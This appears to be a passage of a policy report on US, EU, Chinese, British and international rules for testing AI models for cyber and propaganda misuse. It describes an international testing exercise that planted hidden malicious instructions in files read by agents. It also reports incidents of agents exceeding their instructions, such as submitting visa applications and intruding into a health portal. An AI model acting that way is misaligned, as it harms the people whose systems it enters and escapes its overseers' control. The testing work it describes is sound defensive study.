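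Universities have done much of the other work, mostly with models already public. No outside organisation seems to routinely test unreleased models, with safeguards off, for their ability to run an influence campaign.

A government could fill that gap cheaply. The 20,000-person trial of personalisation estimated earlier would cost £60,000 in participants' fees, less than the price of two of the software flaws that EquiStamp might have to buy. Governments also know about foreign operations that developers can't see, and they don't have a commercial interest in selling a model.

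The government and the opposition both want hospitals to be secure against cyberattacks, but a governing party has a direct interest in what persuades voters. In a persuasion trial, ministers could have a government institute study only arguments against their own policies, then press developers to make models refuse to produce those arguments. They could also keep the results private and use what they learned about swaying undecided voters in their next campaign.

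Governments can take part in this testing despite these dangers. An institute can measure how far a model shifts opinion without ruling on which opinions are acceptable, as the existing trials did. The safest arrangement would be for universities, or an audit office that answers to the legislature, to run the tests with public money and a legal right of access. An independent panel would choose the issues, and the model would argue both sides of each. Ministers would receive the average results when everyone else did, and nobody in government would receive transcripts or data on individual participants.

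Citizens should want their government to pay for such tests on those terms. If ministers insist on choosing the issues or seeing the results first, universities would be better testers, even though they would have to wait until a model was public.

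## How United States guidance and law developed

Presidents have set most of the federal rules on testing AI models for misuse, and a later president can cancel them. The October 2023 executive order that Shavit and colleagues cited as guidance still being developed lasted less than 15 months, and most of what has replaced it is voluntary.

| Measure | Who tests | Misuse named | Who checks | Binding on companies? |
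|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Developers, who had to report their results | Cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, among others | Commerce Department | Yes, until January 2025 |
| NIST's misuse guidance (drafts of 2024 and 2025) | Mainly developers | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons in most detail | Nobody | No |
| CAISI's agreements (renewed and extended in May 2026) | CAISI | National-security risks | CAISI | Only on companies that sign |
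| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) and its framework | Federal agencies | Cyberattacks | National Security Agency | No |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Companies' own teams | Cyber and biological risks | Auditors the companies hire, and their boards | No |
| Incident disclosure (October 2026) | Nobody | Security incidents | A White House task force | Officials call it mandatory but have named no penalty |
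| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Large developers, by methods they choose | Unsupervised cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, among others | State attorney general | Yes |

### The duty to report test results

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that they did. One of the order's three examples was a model that enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets.

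A model met the definition even if its developer released it with safeguards against such uses. The order therefore classified models by capability. This is the right starting point because an attacker may get past the safeguards.

The three examples did not include propaganda, and they mentioned deception only as a way for a model to escape human control. The examples were not meant to be exhaustive, and the order's opening paragraph listed disinformation among the harms of irresponsible use, so an official could have argued that a highly persuasive model was covered. Still, the order gave developers deciding what to test much clearer instructions on cyberattacks.

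According to a summary by LegisTrack, the order directed the Commerce Department to require companies that developed or possessed these models to report on the models' training, who owned the trained models, and the results of red-team tests. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws, and the order's definition included risks from misuse. The order also called for guidelines for red-teaming.

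The reporting duty gave the government a right to see test results, but a company that had run few tests would have had little to report. The duty also did little about deployers, because a firm that rents access to someone else's model neither develops nor possesses it. The maker of a scheduling assistant built on a rented model, for example, would have had nothing to submit.

### NIST's drafts on misuse

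NIST published draft guidance on misuse in July 2024 and a second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in January 2025. Under the guidance's seven objectives, developers should anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan how to manage the risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, deal with it before release, respond to misuse afterwards and be open about what they find. The second draft has appendices on cyber misuse and on chemical and biological misuse.

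NIST's first draft concentrated on the company that originally trains a model, because that company has the most influence over the model's capabilities, safeguards and availability. Deployers and firms that adapt models also had important roles, but the draft said they were "not the focus of this document". The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations that supports open models, quoted this passage and wanted NIST to set out responsibilities for everyone in the supply chain. The second draft partly did this. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed its expanded guidance for other parties and its added detail on when developers should take each step.

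NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before the order behind it was revoked. The consultation closed on 15 March, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records no later step. An update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) describes the project as still active in August 2025, but NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version. An evaluator can still use the draft as a checklist, but shouldn't tell customers that following it means meeting a federal standard.

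### From safety institute to CAISI

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order. He considered the duty to submit safety tests too burdensome and bad for innovation, according to CIO Dive.

The government kept its testing body, the US AI Safety Institute, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI is the AI industry's main government contact for testing and developing good practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wider shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks, and the new name fits that shift.

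CAISI can't compel a developer to hand over a model, so it works through agreements. Its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that they didn't cover every frontier company or provide for telling the public about the tests. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

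Edwards reports that the new agreements let specialists from across the government take part through a task force called TRAINS. The agreements cover national security, which could include foreign propaganda, but CAISI's published evaluations of Kimi K3 and of cheating by agents both concerned cyber tasks.

CAISI, the institution behind these agreements, is fragile. Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The whole budget would buy five to ten sets of the unpublished software flaws that EquiStamp priced. CAISI dismissed a director within days of hiring him in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. By November it had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had changed its name again,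 to CAISSI, to include "superintelligence", the president's preferred term.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or withhold findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, and as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has interfered.

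### The executive order of June 2026

The release of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded the White House to take a larger part in testing. The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
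2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

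Every step is optional for the developer. The order also rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day review, and industry leaders reportedly pressed for 14 days, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*. Thirty days is enough for many cyber tests if the government already has a suitable range. A tester running one copy of GPT-6 Astra at a time could finish 16 runs on the Zero Energy range in that period, at the model's median pace. But AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, so the agencies have to start designing tests before a new model arrives.

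The order doesn't mention propaganda or manipulation, and the 30-day limit would work badly for a persuasion test. A trial that contacts participants again after a month would use up the whole period before anyone had analysed the results.

The First Amendment may partly explain the omission, since it protects most political speech, including much that is false. Cyberattacks, by contrast, are already crimes, and the order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who commit them with AI. The First Amendment gives Congress good reason to be careful about banning AI propaganda, but it is a weak reason not to measure how persuasive a model is, because a test doesn't stop anyone from speaking.

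### An unpublished framework

The White House finished its framework for these voluntary tests by the deadline at the start of August, as Stanciuc reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). On 4 August, officials explained the framework to leading companies, and the companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026).

The order makes the benchmark classified but not the framework, which the White House still decided not to publish. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said the White House would not necessarily share unclassified material with everyone. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

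Most of what outsiders know comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites people familiar with the discussions. They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It probably won't cover companies with less advanced models. During the 30-day review, which involves several agencies, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs everyone who uses it.

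Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This lets the government test something close to what customers will get. AISI changed its estimate of Mythos Preview's capability when it received a newer version. But by then the developer's staff have been using the model for some time, and a late test would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test.

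Excluding open models leaves a larger gap, because a test could prevent people from getting an open model only if it took place before release. The White House may have left open models out because American agencies have little power over foreign developers such as Moonshot AI, but that doesn't explain why it excluded American companies' open models, since those companies could take part on the same voluntary terms as other developers.

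Keeping the tests secret is easier to justify than keeping the rules secret. Publishing the benchmark tasks could help attackers and make the tasks less reliable for testing later models, but publishing the conditions for joining the scheme, or the length of the review, would do neither.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that no outsider can catch errors. She proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. She also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would leave the benchmark classified, so they meet the need for secrecy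 better than publishing everything would.

A voluntary scheme also depends on companies' willingness to take part, and the Congressional Research Service warns that important developers could refuse. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, which may make developers reluctant to refuse even though they could legally ignore the scheme. Such informal pressure can get models tested, but it gives neither companies nor the public a stable rule to rely on.

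Congress has considered firmer rules. One bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. Another, still a discussion draft in July 2026, would set out security testing for frontier models.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on what he calls super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies promised to form internal teams to monitor their models' capabilities, to work with independent auditors and to have an independent committee oversee the teams. Trump called these promises morally binding, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026).

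The Accord could still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that didn't sign. If an unaudited model contributed to a serious attack, for example, a victim's lawyers might ask why its developer had skipped a precaution that competitors had accepted.

On 3 December, administration officials met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX to set dates. Microsoft, which signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, was not among them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the timetable:

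| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| By 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| By 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| By 31 January 2027, as an aim | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors may therefore arrive a month before they have a minimum standard to audit against. That could work if they help write demanding standards, but the companies are hiring them and will decide what to adopt. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), the signatories also plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for standards on auditing internal controls. Common standards would make it easier to compare companies, but an industry group is an odd choice to write them alone,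 since its members share an interest in an audit they can all pass.

The planned controls cover critical areas, including cyber and biological security. One stated purpose is to ensure that models don't enter digital systems "in unexpected ways". This addresses agents that exceed their instructions, as in the summer's incidents, more directly than people who deliberately use an agent to attack someone. A company could have excellent controls on its agents' unexpected behaviour and still know little about deliberate misuse. None of the published commitments mentions propaganda.

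### Mandatory disclosure without a stated penalty

In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies must disclose security incidents involving their models and repair the harm. It called this a national-security obligation rather than a voluntary step, as Aydogan reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). Anthropic had just told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government form. The department processed none of them, and the model didn't compromise any department systems.

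The task force named no enforcement mechanism or penalty. The order on terminology that Trump signed on the same day as the Accord places no duties on private parties, and the June order relies on voluntary cooperation, so neither provides an obvious legal basis. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may comply anyway. According to ASPI, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called in the same period for a law requiring that victims be told when a rogue agent breaks into their systems. Such a law would be more dependable than an announcement.

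A duty to disclose incidents, even one backed by a penalty, would not require anyone to test agents. The government would learn what went wrong only after an agent had reached someone's computer. Disclosure could still improve later tests, because evaluators would learn which failures occur in practice and could add them to their threat models.

### What the states require

States have gone further than the federal government in making duties enforceable. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, how they use outside evaluators and how the results affect release. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their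 assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

The law requires a developer to describe its testing method and follow it, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. It doesn't prescribe a test or require an outside audit, so a developer with a weak method can comply by describing it honestly. Publishing the frameworks still helps, because customers and researchers can compare them and criticise the weakest. California has since also taken up the idea of licensed independent verifiers, who would check what developers publish.

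SB 53 covers cyberattacks only narrowly. As enacted, the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident of a listed kind could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help to a person is enough for weapons of mass destruction, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore covers what Liu and colleagues call autonomy and leaves out most uplift. It excludes an attack in which a criminal directs each stage, however much the model speeds up the work. People approved the main escalations in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, so whether even that case would qualify could be disputed.

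Manipulation and propaganda are not on the list. An influence campaign would also rarely meet the threshold for deaths or damage. That threshold resembles the one OpenAI used when it removed persuasion from its framework.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and regulates large developers in a similar way to California's law. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

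Both laws are aimed at companies that train frontier models. Neither requires a firm that only builds a product on one of those models to test what its customers could do with the product. The outreach agent in the earlier illustration, which has a donor database and can email strangers, would fall outside both laws, even if the developer of the underlying model complied with every requirement.

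## How guidance and law developed in other countries and internationally

The Bletchley Declaration was the other document that Shavit and colleagues cited for guidance on testing. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to it at a summit in England in November 2023. The UK government published the text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration gives companies that develop unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them. The signatories were especially concerned about misuse and loss of control in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI that amplifies disinformation.

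The Declaration therefore named both kinds of misuse that the white paper describes, but it set no test for either and gave deployers no specific duties. Later agreements added detail about how developers should manage risk. The EU went furthest in turning both concerns into legal duties.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

Governments and leading AI companies made a separate, non-binding agreement at Bletchley to test models before and after release. Britain's new AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), was to do some of the testing. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said companies shouldn't "mark their own homework". But Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted that it was unclear which models the agreement covered or when they would be tested. By late April 2024, three of the four major developers that had agreed to give the institute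 access before release had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, shows that they agreed to:

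- assess the risks of their most capable models before release and, as appropriate, during training, taking foreseeable misuse into account;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without further protection;
- explain what they would do if a model reached a threshold, and not develop or release it at all if they couldn't keep the risk below that level;
- publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

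The companies promised to consider outside evaluators' results only "as appropriate", and they kept the right to set their own thresholds. The commitments do not name cyberattacks or propaganda as misuses to test for. The companies also committed to helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images, but not AI-generated text such as propaganda emails.

The main result was a set of published frameworks, which outsiders can at least compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined those of 12 developers and found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would score 54%, so the companies could do much better without inventing anything new.

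Later summits did little to make these promises stricter. In Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries signed a declaration that endorsed voluntary measures led by industry. The United States signed it, but the head of its delegation said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, thought the commitments had some value and that countries should build binding law on them.

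### What the institutes learned from testing agents together

Cooperation between government testers has produced more practical guidance than the summits. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU endorsed working together on the science of AI safety, and an international network of institutes followed. The network's third joint testing exercise, in 2025, was its first on agents. Testers from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the exercise in *International Joint Testing Exercise* as a study of test methods rather than a ranking of models, and they do not name the models.

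Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. In some tasks, a dishonest user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, an honest user's request led the agent to a file containing hidden malicious instructions. In a third group, used only to test for leaks, an honest user unknowingly asked for something risky. This design tests misuse separately from attacks on the agent, a distinction that the Singaporean and Australian guidance for deployers mostly doesn't make.

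One agent behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%. In an earlier exercise with chatbots, the best results had reached about 99%. This suggests that agents are harder to make safe, but the scoring exaggerates the gap because an agent's safety score could fall when it was unable to carry out a task. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks for this reason. Seah and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each type of scenario, so someone testing for misuse should report the malicious tasks separately.

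The French team also proposed recording how often an agent fully completes a harmful task, as well as how often it refuses. An agent that agrees to everything but can't use its tools is less dangerous today than one that agrees half the time and succeeds. The first agent may become more dangerous after an upgrade, so evaluators need both figures.

The exercise also gives reason to distrust automatic scoring. Two language models judged the agents' behaviour and disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time on average. The models were usually more lenient. One task was to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the models classified the request as harmless. Evaluators who use a model to score thousands of runs should have people check a sample in every language and every type of task.

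In the cyber part, which AISI led, testers from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open-weight models on two public sets of security puzzles. They changed one setting at a time and made ten attempts at each task. Three of their findings would help anyone planning a similar test:

- **Attempts.** On the easier set, one model solved 57% of the tasks in some attempts but not others, so a single attempt would often have misled the testers. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.
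- **Token budget.** Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. One model used up its budget on about 81% of the harder tasks it failed, but more tokens didn't help because it kept repeating unproductive work.
- **Faulty environments.** The models ran into bugs in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The tasks were still solvable, but the bugs may have lowered the scores.

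When testing newer models, evaluators should try several token budgets on a few tasks first rather than copy the 2.5-million-token limit, because these models can make good use of far larger budgets. They should also check randomness settings such as temperature. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, hurt one model and barely affected the other. Seah and colleagues identify the sensitive model as Model E, while AISI's summary calls it Model F, so readers using this result should go by the data in the full report.

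The exercise covered fraud but not political propaganda. No model's release depended on it, and the network gained no power over developers. One participant, the European Commission's AI Office, was due to gain such power under EU law, which makes it the supervisor of developers of general-purpose models. The office ran some of the cyber tests, according to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

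### Which developers the EU requires to test

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places the heaviest testing duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks and work inside many products. Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk that the most capable models will cause harm that spreads widely through the EU's market or society.

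The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, and the EU has no revenue test. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model doesn't present such risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach.

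Under Article 55, these providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and attack. The duties also apply to foreign companies that put such a model on the EU market and to providers of open-weight models in this class. Providers of other general-purpose models mainly have to document the model, including its evaluation results, and give information to the firms that build on it. They don't have to run adversarial tests for systemic risk.

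The Act doesn't specify which tests to run. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives much of this detail. Signing is voluntary. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, and one that doesn't sign has to show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

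### How the Code treats cyberattacks and manipulation

The Code requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks. Two are loss of control over a model and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other two, harmful manipulation and cyber offence, are close to the personalised propaganda and cyberattacks that Shavit and colleagues named.

The Code's "cyber offence" risk covers models that enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model can pose this risk by making attacks much easier for people with little skill or by making skilled attackers much more effective. The definition therefore covers models that help human attackers as well as those that attack autonomously, whereas California's law excludes cyberattacks that a person directs. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported would be an obvious threat model under the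 Code.

The Code defines "harmful manipulation" as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting on large populations or important decision-makers. It particularly emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. These provisions come closer to covering individualised propaganda than anything in the American measures. They probably also explain why OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers influence operations.

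The Code accepts many kinds of evidence, including benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and human-uplift studies, and the company chooses among them. A company could therefore assess manipulation using only a simulated campaign, without a persuasion trial on people. But the Code requires companies to draw out a model's capabilities well enough to match what realistic attackers could achieve, which gives the Commission grounds to question a test that used a tiny token budget or left the safeguards on.

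The Act lets developers use their own staff as testers. The Code also asks signatories to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model for systemic risks. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if it can show that the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one already assessed. It can also go without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

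The second exception could matter a good deal for propaganda, because few outside evaluators test for influence campaigns. A developer might search in good faith, find no one and release the model based on its own results. Public funding for such evaluators would add a second opinion and also make the exception harder to use.

### What the Commission can enforce

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers only followed a year later. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to:

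- demand documents and information, including test results;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the company's information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk;
- demand access for that purpose, through the programming interface or other technical means, including source code;
- require a company to comply or reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
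- fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum EU fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's right of access may prove more important than the fines. The Commission can demand access to a model sold in the EU, whereas AISI and CAISI need the developer's permission. But the right is mainly for checking compliance, and it doesn't guarantee that somebody independent will test every model before release. The Commission also needs skilled staff to use this power.

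### What falls on deployers

The AI Act uses the word "deployer" differently from Shavit and colleagues. In the Act, a company that builds a product on someone else's model and sells it under its own name is the "provider" of an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the product in its work. In the earlier illustration, the firm that sells the outreach agent would be a provider, and a charity that uses it would be a deployer.

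Neither the provider nor the deployer of an AI system has a general duty to run misuse evaluations. The closest duties, which don't apply yet, are in the rules for high-risk systems, including systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. The provider must identify the risks of the system's intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and test the system before selling it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign someone to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and report serious incidents.

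Whether the rules for high-risk systems cover the firm's outreach agent will depend largely on the word "intended". They should cover it if the firm markets it to political campaigns for persuading voters. They may not if the firm markets it to charities and a customer secretly uses it for politics, which is the kind of use a misuse evaluation is meant to find. The exemption for campaign tools whose output voters never see directly wouldn't apply to an agent that emails voters.

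Other provisions of the Act apply whatever the product's intended purpose. One bans using AI for purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Others require some disclosure, such as telling people they are talking to an AI system if this isn't obvious. These rules could make a propaganda campaign illegal, but they don't require anyone to check beforehand whether a product would help to run one.

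### When modifying a model brings a provider's duties

A company that trains an existing model further can become the provider of a general-purpose model itself. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggests that the company takes on a provider's duties if the further training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original model has systemic risk and the company can't find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

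Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts the line at 10²⁵. Two firms adapt it for writing to voters:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | 10²¹ operations | 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Share of the original training | About 0.003% | 40% |
| Approximate computing cost | $1,400 | $17 million |
| Position under the guidelines | Provider of a product only | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
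| Duty to evaluate the model for systemic risk | No | Yes |

The costs are based on the assumption that a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Only Firm B would have to notify the Commission and evaluate its modified model, including for cyber offence and manipulation, even if Firm A's training had made the model more persuasive or less likely to refuse requests.

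The one-third threshold is sensible for deciding who has effectively built a new model. It works poorly for deciding who should test for misuse, because training away refusals takes very little computing power and extra training can also make a model more persuasive. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still consider the effects of a smaller modification. Firm A should repeat the refusal tests anyway.

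### China's tests of public services

China puts its testing duty on whoever offers a generative AI service to the public on the mainland. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and have its algorithm registered with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees the process. The measures can apply even to a company that uses another firm's model through a programming interface. In this respect, China's duty covers deployers more directly than the EU's.

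The tests mainly cover what the service says. A technical document from February 2024, which became the basis of a national standard the following year, lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and infringement of people's rights. The company tests its service on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. Testing for excessive refusals is good practice that safety tests elsewhere often omit.

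These tests check a service's safeguards one answer at a time. They don't measure whether an agent could break into a network or run twenty fictional accounts for a month. They also treat political speech that the state forbids as the danger, so a service could pass while helping to write propaganda that the state favours. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary document from the same standards committee, lists cyberattacks and "cognitive warfare" among the possible abuses of AI, but the numerical tests don't cover a campaign of either kind.

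The duty applies to public services in China, so it does little to control how people abroad use a Chinese open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, once they have downloaded it.

### Britain's plans and the London principles

Britain has one of the best-known testing institutes but no law that requires developers to let it test their models. On 12 October 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is about protecting essential services. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the amendments would deal with AI-powered threats and loss of control, including by identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses. The Emirati state news agency, WAM (2026), said more cautiously that the government was "examining stronger legal protections".

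Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that the value of compulsory reporting would depend on which organisations it covers and how the law defines "frontier" and "incident". He also argued that companies need to monitor agents while they run, since an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to come to light. Including near misses in the reports is a good idea, because evaluators can learn as much from an agent that a barrier stopped as from one that got through. But reporting rules wouldn't require anyone to run a misuse evaluation before release.

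On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed when Britain hosts the G20 summit in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how well companies manage risk, and public benefit. AISI is due to propose technical standards for discussion before the summit. Common standards might let one country rely on another's test results. Britain and Canada also want to make this easier under a partnership they renewed in October, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

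American support for a compact is doubtful. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's position with that of President Trump, who has dismissed the need for international guardrails. A compact without the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, could still improve test methods but would probably not guarantee access.

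King Charles hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, which some news reports had expected to be an AI safety summit. There, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions on international affairs, published ten principles that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and others had helped develop. Under the principles, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and humans must remain in control, according to the Associated Press's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

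The principles aren't meant to prescribe a regulatory system, as IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers now had to turn them into practice, which includes being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. Shavit and colleagues had left much the same question open three years earlier. Outside the EU, China and a few American states, the answer still depends mostly on what companies agree to do:

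| Jurisdiction | Who must test | Misuse named | Who checks | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Cyber offence, harmful manipulation and weapons of mass destruction, in the Code | European Commission, with outside evaluators under the Code | The Act does. The Code is one way to comply |
| United Kingdom | Nobody. AISI tests by agreement | Cyberattacks, weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, among AISI's concerns | AISI | No. Incident-reporting rules are planned |
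| China | Companies offering generative AI to the public | Mainly forbidden content | Cyberspace Administration of China | The measures do. The test standard is formally a recommendation |
| United States, federal | Nobody. Companies can volunteer | Mostly cyberattacks | NSA, CAISI and auditors the companies hire | Mostly no |
| California | Large developers, by methods they choose | Unsupervised cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, among others | State attorney general | Yes |
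| Singapore | Nobody. Guidance advises deployers to test | Mostly malfunctions, not misuse | Nobody | No |
| International agreements | Developers, by promise | Cyberattacks and disinformation at Bletchley, severe risks in general at Seoul | Nobody | No |
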